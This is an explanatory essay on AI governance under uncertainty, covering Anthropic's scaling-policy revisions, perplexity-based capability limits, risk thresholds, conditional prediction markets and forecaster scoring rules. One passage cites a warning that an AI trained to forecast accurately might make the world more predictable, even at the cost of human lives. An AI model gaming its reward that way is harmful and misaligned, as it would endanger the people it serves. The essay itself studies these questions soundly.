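An easy test makes it hard to tell whether X holds. Suppose that every model with the capability passes the test, but so do 30% of models without it. A model that fails then lacks the capability. If a model passes, someone who thought the capability 50% likely now thinks it 77% likely, someone who started at 20% moves to 45%, and someone who started at 2% moves to 6%. The safeguard in the opening example, which costs 2 units, is worth adopting if X is more than one third likely. The first two people would now adopt it and the third would not, so they still have the disagreement about timing that the commitment was meant to avoid.

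The company could promise to act whenever a model passes, but the sceptic would have reason to object. On the sceptic's figures, 31% of models would pass and nearly all of those would be harmless, so the rule would do about 0.4 units worse on average than doing nothing. The sceptic had agreed to safeguards if X happened, but this rule would require them whenever nobody could rule X out.

### Safeguards without proof

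Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic's policy matched capability thresholds with groups of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As of May 2025, it allowed the company to release or store a model only if the model was far enough from the thresholds or the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

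The first version of Anthropic's safety policy required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards and would instead trigger further testing. This revised P(H|X), which was reasonable if the original estimate was too high. But it also meant that people who had agreed on what to do about X could not be sure the agreement would last until X occurred.

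Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, mainly to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, though it had not shown that its model had crossed the threshold. That month it also narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards.

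When it released version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described its position on biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it couldn't make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence of high risk either. The laboratory trial didn't settle the question, and such trials take so long that companies have stronger models by the time the results arrive. The threshold for AI research was becoming ambiguous too. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that this was getting harder to establish and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

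Ambiguous test results did little harm in 2025 because the safeguards were affordable. A company can reasonably adopt an inexpensive safeguard when the condition that triggers it is only fairly likely to have been met. The next level of safeguards would have been much more expensive. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible". The ambiguity also gave Anthropic a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act, which had been one of the policy's original purposes.

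### The promise that Anthropic dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own whenever its safeguards fall short of what a threshold requires. It lists what the whole industry should do at each threshold, and separately what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks from its models.

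Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. It will hold back a highly capable model that lacks a strong safety case if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have a similarly capable model. It will also delay if every rival with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. These conditions are probably harder to observe than the capability thresholds were.

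Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, led the rewrite. He argued that the company might need to protect its models against states within about two years, and that it had no plausible way to do so by then without a pause that could last for years. Some rivals would treat such a pause as an opportunity. The old policy also put pressure on the people who assessed the models, because announcing that one had crossed the next threshold could do the company great damage. Karnofsky did not think they had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure. He also expected most people to see a pause as a false alarm if Anthropic paused while the evidence was still ambiguous.

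His point about rivals is a version of the argument that someone else will build it anyway. Anthropic gives no figure for how likely that is, and writes in the policy only that a situation in which rivals continue without strong safeguards "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it".

Critics replied that Anthropic had dropped a conditional promise just as its condition was close to being met. One recalled more than a dozen conversations in which employees had presented the policy as binding, and another believed that people had made career decisions because of it. Critics argued that if the company could rewrite the promise at any time, a pause had always depended on whether its leaders wanted one. Some also pointed out that those leaders had a large financial interest in not pausing.

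Karnofsky accepted part of the blame for the impression that the policy was binding, but said that a pause by one company had never been a main goal. Both sides can cite his 2024 primer. In it, he defines an if-then commitment as including delay "if needed", and the definition does not mention rivals. But he also warns that voluntary commitments will not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he suggests an escape clause for a company whose less careful rivals are close to overtaking it.

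Using an escape clause is different from rewriting the policy beforehand, though. Wording that METR proposed in 2023 would have required a company that invoked such a clause to tell its staff, its board and the government that its AI development was no longer safe. Karnofsky doubted that such an announcement would cause much alarm. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy keeps part of this requirement. If Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies heavily on its rivals' behaviour to justify going ahead, it must explain this in a risk report, and its board and an independent trust must approve.

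For a government deciding whether to rely on such a promise, the dispute is about another conditional probability, the chance that the company keeps its word if X happens. In the opening example, waiting for X and then buying the safeguard is worth 2.4 units when X is 80% likely. If the company has only an even chance of keeping its promise, waiting is worth 1.2 units. Good behaviour before X is weak evidence that the company will keep its promise, because the promise requires very little of the company until X happens.

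Some evidence supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get more done. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished in October 2026, after a comparison that covered the biological filters. However, the company assessed its own success, and the goal was much easier than protecting a model from a hostile state.

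### "Low" risk in the risk reports

A risk report covers the overall danger, so it could in principle supply the P(H) that an if-then commitment leaves out. Anthropic announced that the reports would "quantify risk", but its policy does not require them to state a probability. For each threat, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk.

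In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risks from automated AI research were low. METR, which saw a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). "Low" is enough for a reader who wants to know whether to be alarmed, but a legislature would need a more exact estimate. If "low" means a 0.1% chance of losing 100 units, a safeguard that halves the loss is worth at most 0.05 units, but if it means a 3% chance, the same safeguard is worth up to 1.5 units.

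Anthropic and METR were much more exact about the speed of progress. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, its threshold for AI research. METR calculated from the private version that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97, and judged it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. The danger is presumably almost the same at 1.97 as at 2.00, but the difference matters when a commitment has a sharp threshold.

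### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly. In version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current in December 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects a company-wide doubling in the pace of progress. The pace must be double both the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research and the pace the company would expect without that contribution. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration. Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so even a company with perfect records has to estimate that pace. The threshold is also met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

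On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

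Acting on an expectation makes sense when safeguards take time to build and the evidence arrives late. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time the scores show an acceleration, the research behind it is already over. In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened.

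But a commitment that takes effect when a company expects X does require an estimate of P(X). Anthropic has not published how likely a doubling must be before it counts as expected, or which future models it has in mind. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help other developers to speed up. Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Outsiders can therefore see the decision but not the forecast behind it. Companies could avoid this by letting outside evaluators make the forecasts that trigger restrictions.

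Meeting the threshold calls for detailed records of AI development, ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether models behave as intended, and risk reports with external review, but it does not commit Anthropic to a pause. Anthropic's announcement that it had met the threshold fits Karnofsky's prediction that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk if the consequences were less severe. It fits the critics' complaint equally well, because it came less than nine months after Anthropic dropped the promise that could have made such an announcement very expensive.

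### A limit on capability itself

Much of the trouble with ambiguous thresholds comes from trying to measure dangerous abilities directly. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a simpler measure in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would evolve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each one. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, thought this amounted to having no limits.

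The proposed measure is perplexity, which depends on how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant. Take the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave every correct piece of text a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Lower values are better. The loss uses the same logarithmic scoring rule that McCaslin and colleagues used for forecasts of extinction, but applies it to words.

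OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures to start the discussion. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his scheme, in which each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. This is an if-then commitment with an unusually visible condition. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress.

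Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that a full system of limits would have to address three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. One is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and put more effort into that stage. This is a serious weakness, since a low loss may go with dangerous abilities today partly because no company has a reason to separate them, and a binding limit would give companies a reason to do so.

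The warning a margin provides can also shrink quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin of 0.02 would have given 11 months' warning at the old rate, but gives less than seven weeks at the new one. A company that set its margin in 2025 and took a year to build the safeguards would have finished them long after they were needed.

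### Thresholds set by risk

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that a company or regulator instead start by deciding how much risk is too much. It might rule, for instance, that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold, because whether a capability is tolerable can depend on the safeguards. A risk threshold also requires people to state how much harm they would accept, which a capability threshold leaves implicit.

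Risk is harder to measure than capability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommend using risk thresholds to choose capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. Karnofsky's tripwire could be set this way. Suppose a regulator will accept a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe and expects one serious attempt every two years. The tripwire should then be a success rate of about 2%, below the 10% Karnofsky suggested. If the regulator expects one attempt every twenty years, the tripwire should be about 20%.

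Anthropic's chief executive rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). That is a good reason to estimate the probability separately for each set of safeguards, as a risk threshold requires, rather than leave probabilities out.

Legislation has so far focused more on capability thresholds than on limits to the probability of harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards they apply. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but sets no maximum probability for such harm.

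The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further. Companies that sign it must estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, although they may do so in words. They must define tiers of risk based on model capabilities, and may add risk estimates to those tiers. They must also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A regulator with that estimate would have some idea of P(X), and could judge whether work needs to start now on safeguards that take two years to build.

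## The two-coin market experiment

A regulator who asks AI companies when their models will become dangerous may get answers that suit the companies. Prediction markets draw on anyone willing to bet, and people who bet on those answers lose money if the answers are wrong. A government could open a conditional market for each policy it is considering and compare the forecasts of harm. Since the government would be choosing the policy, it would need P(H|do X), but the prices might only reflect P(H|X).

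### How a conditional market works

A contract in an ordinary prediction market might pay $1 if a harm happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract trades at 8 cents, the traders collectively put the chance of harm at about 8%. In a conditional market, with its refund if X doesn't happen, someone who pays c dollars for a contract expects to gain

P(X) × (P(H|X) − c)

Traders' expected profit is zero when the price c equals P(H|X). At a lower price they can profit by buying, and at a higher one by selling, so trading should push the price towards the conditional probability. P(X) affects how much traders expect to earn, but not the price at which they break even.

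The economist Robin Hanson showed how to get the same result without refunds. The slides for his 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, use the example of whether moving troops would lead to war. An exchange sells a pair of tickets for $1, one worth $1 if the troops move and the other worth $1 if they stay. Traders use the "troops move" tickets, instead of cash, to buy tickets worth $1 if the troops move and war follows. If the troops stay, both kinds of ticket in that trade are worthless, so nobody gains or loses by it. The exchange rate between these two kinds of ticket is the probability of war if the troops move. A matching market gives the probability of war if they stay, and a general can compare the two.

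In 1999, Hanson had proposed using such comparisons to advise decisions, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Notes of a conversation with him published by Open Philanthropy (2014) give two possible uses. An aid organisation could fund the projects that traders expect to reduce deaths most, and markets could forecast a company's share price depending on whether its chief executive leaves in the next quarter. "Futarchy" is Hanson's name for governing a country this way. Voters and their representatives would decide what counts as success and how to measure it, and the government would adopt the policies that markets forecast would succeed most.

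### A treaty that looks dangerous

The blogger Dynomight objects that conditional prices show what tends to accompany a decision, not what the decision causes. A hypothetical AI treaty shows how much the two can differ. In some possible worlds, the situation is alarming because AI is advancing dangerously, and in the rest it is calm. The treaty halves the risk of harm in both, but governments are much more likely to sign it in an alarming world.

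| World | How likely | Chance of a treaty | Harm with treaty | Harm without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 20% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Calm | 80% | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |

Governments sign the treaty in 20% of all futures, and four fifths of those futures are alarming. Only 5% of the futures without a treaty are alarming. The conditional probabilities are therefore

P(H | treaty) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 8.1%

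P(H | no treaty) = 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%

The treaty halves the risk, but a minister who compared these prices might conclude that it quadruples it. To find the actual effect, we have to keep the mix of worlds the same in both cases. Imposing the treaty in every world would give a risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2.4%, and withholding it in every world would give 4.8%.

Traders who understand this still can't profit by correcting the prices. Suppose one sells treaty contracts at 2.4 cents because the risk would be 2.4% if someone imposed the treaty. The bets stand only if governments sign, which usually happens in an alarming world, so the trader pays out an average of 8.1 cents per contract and loses 5.7 cents. The prices are also right for some purposes. An insurer that learns only that governments have signed the treaty should raise its estimate of the risk from 3.18% to 8.1%.

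A real market raised the same difficulty in 2022. Traders were betting on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over part of Ukraine. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), Dynomight reported a price of 18% if NATO declared one, and used other markets to work out a figure of 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thought the risk was probably higher with a no-fly zone because NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate. But a no-fly zone would also show that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had realised, and might be about to take other risks. We can't tell from the prices how much of the difference comes from the no-fly zone itself.

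The outcome can also cause the decision. Voters might demand a treaty on carbon emissions because emissions have risen, in which case a useless treaty would look as though it increased them. Dynomight suggests setting an early deadline for the decision and a later date for the outcome, since events in two years' time can't cause a decision made next month. That rules out reverse causation, but a hidden common cause could still affect both the decision and the outcome. In the AI example, that cause is how alarming the world already is before anyone signs.

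Another remedy is to run separate markets for each kind of world. For alarming worlds, traders would forecast 10% with the treaty and 20% without it. For calm worlds, they would forecast 0.5% and 1%. Weighting these by the chance of each world gives the correct 2.4% and 4.8%. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes this approach as probably impractical, because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of common causes. Ten yes-or-no causes would require 2,048 markets, most of which would end in refunds, and people would still have to agree on which ten causes to use.

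Anders_H preferred to have the government promise to base its decision on the prices alone. This works in the treaty example as long as nobody learns anything new between when the prices form and when the government decides. Signing the treaty would then reveal nothing about the state of the world, so traders would price the contracts at 2.4 and 4.8 cents and the government would sign.

### Why traders bid more for the worse coin

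In June 2025, Dynomight argued that even a binding promise was not enough, and illustrated this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that this is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. Each coin has a market in which contracts pay $1 if the coin lands heads. After the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price, and everyone who bet on the other coin gets their money back.

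Someone who has to choose a coin without further information should choose A, which is slightly more likely to land heads. But a trader can do better by betting on B if other people might find out which kind of coin it is. If they find that B always lands heads, its price rises, it wins and the contract pays $1. If they find that it always lands tails, its price falls, A wins and the trader gets a refund. Contracts on A lack this protection because A can still land tails after it wins.

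Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, turned this into a real market. Under Bailey's rules, everyone would learn 24 hours before trading closed whether coin B was an always-heads coin. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from Manifold's newsletter, reports that traders fairly quickly bid B up to 90%, although everyone knew it had a 59% chance of being an always-heads coin. Another user tried to correct the gap by creating markets based on the two coins' prices, but the gap remained large.

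If traders were certain that the right coin would win, B would be worth almost $1 before the announcement. Hanson allows for some chance, α, that the wrong coin wins after the announcement. The price of B should then be

0.59 × (1 − α) / (0.59 × (1 − α) + 0.41 × α)

With α at 5%, this gives 96 cents. A price of 90 cents corresponds to an α of about 14%, although traders may also have held back to avoid tying up their funds. The price falls to 59 cents only when α is 50%, which would mean that the announcement has no effect on which coin wins.

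The high price didn't make the final choice worse. Once everyone knew what B was, they could bid its price up to nearly $1 or down to nearly nothing, and the market would pick the better coin. Choosing this way produces heads 83.6% of the time (59% from coin B, plus 60% of the remaining 41% from coin A), compared with 60% from always flipping A. Bailey's market was a good way to choose a coin, but its prices before the announcement were badly misleading as estimates of how each coin would land.

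Dynomight then described a version in which the prices could lead to the wrong choice. Each day, someone draws a whole number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the markets close at once and the coin with the higher price wins. A 2 reveals what B is, and any other number changes nothing. The markets therefore have an even chance of closing before anyone knows what B is.

If traders expect B to win whenever the markets close early, there is a 79.5% chance that someone flips B. Of that, 50% comes from an early close and 29.5% from a reveal that B always lands heads. The chance that someone flips B and gets heads is 59%, so the contract on B is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, compared with 60 cents for A. Half the time, the markets therefore close early with B priced higher, even though A is more likely to land heads.

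In this version, the mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger. If B had only a 45% chance of being the always-heads coin, the same calculation would give it a price of 62 cents. A decision maker who followed the prices after an early close would then choose a 45% chance of heads over a 60% chance.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson agrees that the prices in both versions are badly biased and should not be taken at face value, but he disputes that this is a fundamental flaw. The bias arises only if the prices form first, then new information arrives, and then someone makes a decision that depends on that information. He calls this "decision selection bias" and says he first discussed it in a talk in October 1999. He advises against letting events happen in this order.

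He recommends announcing the time of a decision just before making it, so that traders needn't worry about what the decision maker will learn later. In Bailey's market, this would mean ignoring prices from before the announcement about coin B. He would also let people with access to the decision maker's private information trade. If officials in the treaty example knew the world was alarming and traded on it, the prices would move to 10% with the treaty and 20% without, and anyone could see that the treaty helped.

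A decision maker who doesn't know when the choice will come can add a "wait" option. Hanson suggests opening a market just before each possible decision time, with separate contracts for choosing A, choosing B and waiting. No new information would arrive between the pricing and the decision, so A would trade at 60 cents and B at 59. If waiting had no downside and the reveal was sure to come before a final choice, the contract for waiting would correctly have the highest price, about 84 cents, because waiting gives an 83.6% chance of heads.

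Hanson also argues that the bias rarely changes which choice the prices favour. His *Decision Selection Bias* imagines a board that knows exactly what its company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range of possibilities. Each price is then an average over the cases in which the board makes that choice. In the example he designed to show the problem at its worst, the prices favour keeping the executive even though, given what the traders know, the board should dismiss them. When he varied how closely the two values were related, the prices favoured the right choice in most of the other cases he drew.

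Safety measures are likely to be an exception, because people tend to adopt them where the danger is greatest. Suppose the harm in the treaty example is a loss of 100 units and signing the treaty is a loss of 1. The treaty reduces the expected loss from that harm by 10 units in an alarming world and by half a unit in a calm one, so a government that knows which world it is in should sign only in an alarming one. The average loss is then 11 units in futures with a treaty and 1 unit in futures without. A second government that can't tell which world it is in should sign, because its expected loss is 3.4 units with the treaty and 4.8 without. But it might mistake the first government's averages for a reason not to sign.

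### Whether real decisions can avoid the bias

Hanson concedes Dynomight's narrow point that prices can mislead even when everyone is rational and the prices alone determine the choice. But Dynomight's examples don't refute the remedies, because in each example events happen in the order that Hanson warns against. The practical disagreement is over how often a government could avoid that order.

Manifold's newsletter mostly agrees with Hanson. It compares the coin market to gerrymandering, which can distort an election without discrediting elections in general. It also calls the set-up artificial because traders know the exact odds, learn the truth before trading closes, and bet in a market that determines its own outcome.

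Some of these features aren't unusual, though. The bias can arise whenever traders expect someone to learn more before the decision, even if they don't know the exact odds. Market prices would also determine decisions under futarchy.

The newsletter's other evidence is a match of rock-paper-scissors between Manifold's traders and a user called Tumbles. In each round, Tumbles committed to a move in advance, and traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors. The move with the highest price became Manifold's move, and the exchange refunded bets on the other two. Manifold won 4–3. But a player choosing moves at random would win half of such matches, so the result is very weak evidence about futarchy. The newsletter also expresses doubt that the test was meaningful.

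The order of events that causes trouble would be common in decisions about AI. A legislature may debate a bill for months while companies release new models and evaluators publish their results. Prices from the start of the debate would partly reflect what the bill's passage would reveal about those results. Prices from the last hour would be much better, provided the legislators had no private information. If they had received classified briefings, Hanson's remedy would require them to share what they had learned or let someone trade on it, which security agencies would be unlikely to accept. The harm might also happen while the legislature waited for better prices.

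In January 2026, a critic of futarchy went further, arguing that traders can create a misleading link themselves, even with no outside decision maker. The critic's example was a proposal for a huge bronze statue that would cost more than it was worth. If traders believe that markets approve such extravagance only when the economy is strong, they will forecast prosperity if the statue goes ahead, and that forecast may get it approved. The critic's mathematical model assumes this link between approval and the economy rather than deriving it from how people trade, so it shows what such a belief would do but not how often one would arise.

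The treaty example suggests that a belief of this kind could last. Suppose traders think that approval of the treaty would mean other traders had learned something alarming, so they price the treaty contract at 8.1 cents. If no world has a treaty, the no-treaty contract is worth only 4.8 cents, so the government never signs. The exchange then refunds every bet on the treaty, and the 8.1% forecast goes untested, like any conditional forecast whose condition never comes true.

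A trader who knew that the true figure was 2.4% could profit by selling treaty contracts, but only by pushing their price below 4.8 cents, so that the treaty went ahead and the bets stood. A trader who ran out of money at 5 cents would only get a refund. *conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* (2024) notes a similar lack of incentive to correct a price when the market will probably end in a refund. A large, well-informed trader could therefore correct the mistake, while many small ones might each decide that it wasn't worth trying. The outcome depends on how much money the market attracts, and the coin experiment doesn't help to predict that.

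On 30 January 2026, Hanson added a note to *Decision Selection Bias* saying that the writer Scott Alexander thought he had a solution. Hanson didn't say whether he agreed. Hanson and Dynomight already agree that making some decisions at random is one remedy, though a government might reasonably hesitate to choose its AI policy that way.

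## Paying forecasters when only one option is tried

Random choice also removes a reason for forecasters to lie. A decision maker can carry out only one option, so nobody finds out whether the forecasts for the others were right. An expert who knows this can sometimes earn more by lying about the best option than by telling the truth, even with no personal interest in the decision.

### How a false forecast pays

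Suppose a government must choose between two safety programmes, A and B, and will carry out whichever looks more likely to succeed. It asks an expert for each programme's probability of success. It then pays the expert for the forecast on the programme it carries out, using the earlier proper scoring rule, 1 − (outcome − forecast)², in dollars. The expert believes A has a 50% chance of success and B a 10% chance.

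If the expert reports both beliefs honestly, the government carries out A and the expert expects to earn $0.75. If the expert reports 5% for A instead, the government carries out B and the expert expects to earn $0.91. The false forecast costs the expert nothing because nobody tries A.

The forecaster earns more by lying because B is easier to predict. A programme that is sure to fail is as predictable as one that is sure to succeed, and the scoring rule rewards correct forecasts of either outcome equally. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) warns that an AI system trained to forecast accurately could have the same incentive to make the world more predictable, and that in the worst case "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

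Refunding bets on the rejected options, as Hanson first proposed for decision markets, doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Current forecasts in the market give solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader expects to profit from correcting the solar forecast.

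Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the scoring rule can't fully solve this. They considered a single expert who cares only about the score. If the decision maker picks an option by a fixed rule with no randomness, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the expert's only best strategy. If the decision maker always picks the best-looking option, and the scoring rule treats good and bad outcomes alike, the expert may have no reason even to identify the best option. In their example with logarithmic scores, the options have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and the expert gains by reporting 20% for the better one so that the other is chosen.

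### Giving every option a chance

Chen and colleagues showed how to restore the expert's incentive to forecast honestly. The decision maker picks an option at random, giving every option some chance, and divides the score by the chance that the picked option had. If an option with a 1% chance is picked, the expert therefore earns a hundred times the usual score. The small chance and the large multiplier cancel out, so the expert expects to earn as much as if the decision maker had tried every option and scored every forecast.

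| Expert's report for A | Expected payment if the government picks the better-looking programme | Expected payment with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | $0.75 | $0.75 + $0.91 = $1.66 |
| 5% | $0.91 | $0.55 + $0.91 = $1.46 |

The totals in the last column are the same whether B's chance is 50% or 1%. Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. Students have reason to prepare for every question only if each one might be marked and the less likely ones count for more.

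In a market, every option must have some chance of being chosen. This rule has technical exceptions when the decision maker consults a single expert, but even then they can't exclude an option for a whole range of forecasts. For instance, the method would fail if they promised never to carry out a programme with a forecast below 20%.

The result also assumes that experts care only about their expected payment, have no stake in the decision and already have the information they need. It further assumes that traders don't mislead others now to profit from correcting them later. Traders have to trust that every option has some chance of being tried, but they don't need to know that chance in advance.

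Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the theory on simulated agents that learned from their payments. When the simulated decision maker chose at random, the agents quickly learned to report accurately. When it always chose the best-looking option, they learned to manipulate it, although its decisions in this simple simulation were often still surprisingly good.

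To keep experts honest, the government must sometimes carry out a programme it believes is worse. If it chooses B with a probability of 1%, the overall chance of success falls only from 50% to 49.6%. But an expert who gave B a 10% chance of success would earn $99 if the government carried out B and it failed. If the probability of choosing B were one in a million, the payment would be $990,000. The average payment stays the same, but the government must be able to afford the largest one, and an expert who dislikes gambling may put little effort into a forecast that almost never pays.

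A trader who makes a forecast worse could also end up owing a lot of money. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) avoids this by having traders pay in advance. Suppose B has a 1% chance of being chosen, and a security pays $100 if the government carries out B and it succeeds. At a forecast of 10%, the security costs 10 cents, its expected value (1% × 10% × $100). The buyer can lose only the 10 cents, but loses it whenever the government chooses A, because there are no refunds. The market's creator still has to cover the large payouts, though *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that passes this risk to a third party.

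### Paying for success instead of accuracy

A government that only wants to make the right choice can avoid these problems by paying the expert for success. If it offers $1 when the chosen programme succeeds, the expert expects 50 cents from A and 10 cents from B, so recommends A. Chen and colleagues suggest that a company could similarly offer one expert a percentage of its profit.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out how much more a decision maker can learn in this way. In a simple version of their scheme, the expert recommends a programme and can buy shares that each pay $1 if it succeeds. The price starts at zero and rises by a cent with each share. An expert who gives A a 50% chance of success buys 50 shares for about $12.50 and expects to get $25 back. If the expert gives B a 10% chance, recommending B would mean buying ten shares for about 50 cents and expecting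 $1 back. The expert therefore recommends A, and the number of shares bought shows the decision maker the 50% estimate.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if the decision maker doesn't choose at random, payments that reliably get an expert to recommend the best option can't also give the expert a positive reason to be honest about anything except that option's expected value. A regulator could learn which AI project was worth most overall, but it couldn't separately reward an honest forecast of the chance that the project would cause an epidemic, or any forecast for the projects it rejected. It would also have to put a value on every possible outcome, including disasters, before asking the expert.

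*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules* offers a partial solution.

The 2025 paper covers cases where the decision maker already knows that the options differ in value by at least a certain amount. If their chances of success differ by at least 10 percentage points, the government can pay the forecaster $1 for success plus an accuracy bonus of less than 10 cents. The bonus is then too small for the forecaster to gain by recommending a worse option.

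Paying for success is harder with several experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, the payments can't let any expert profit from the project's failure, so someone who expected an AI project to end badly could decline to buy shares but couldn't bet against it. The decision maker also can't pay experts according to how much their evidence changes its mind. Even someone with nothing useful to add can expect to earn something.

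### Experts who care about the decision

Many of the people who know most about an AI system work for the company that wants to release it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studied advisers with this sort of stake. In the paper's example, a mayor will move a ceremony from a park to a banquet hall if rain looks likely, and the weather forecaster gets a kickback if it is held in the hall.

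Suppose the mayor moves the ceremony if the forecast chance of rain is 40% or more, and the forecaster believes the chance is 30%. Under the same scoring rule as before, reporting 40% costs the forecaster only 0.1² dollars, or 1 cent, so any larger kickback makes the lie worthwhile.

Boutilier proposes adjusting the payment to cancel the forecaster's stake, for instance by deducting the value of the kickback whenever the ceremony is in the hall. The mayor can check the forecast wherever the ceremony is held, because the venue doesn't affect the weather. But the mayor has to know what the kickback is worth. If the mayor's estimate is wrong by 1 cent, the forecaster may still gain by shifting the forecast by up to 10 points. Multiplying the score by 100 would reduce that to 1 point.

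With AI, the stakes are far larger and harder to estimate. If a company expected to make $1 billion from releasing a model, a regulator could cancel out that stake only by charging about that much for permission to release it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) points out that choosing at random doesn't remove the problem when the stakes are intrinsic to the adviser. A regulator can divide a forecaster's score by the chance of choosing the option that was tried, but it can't do the same to the company's profits.

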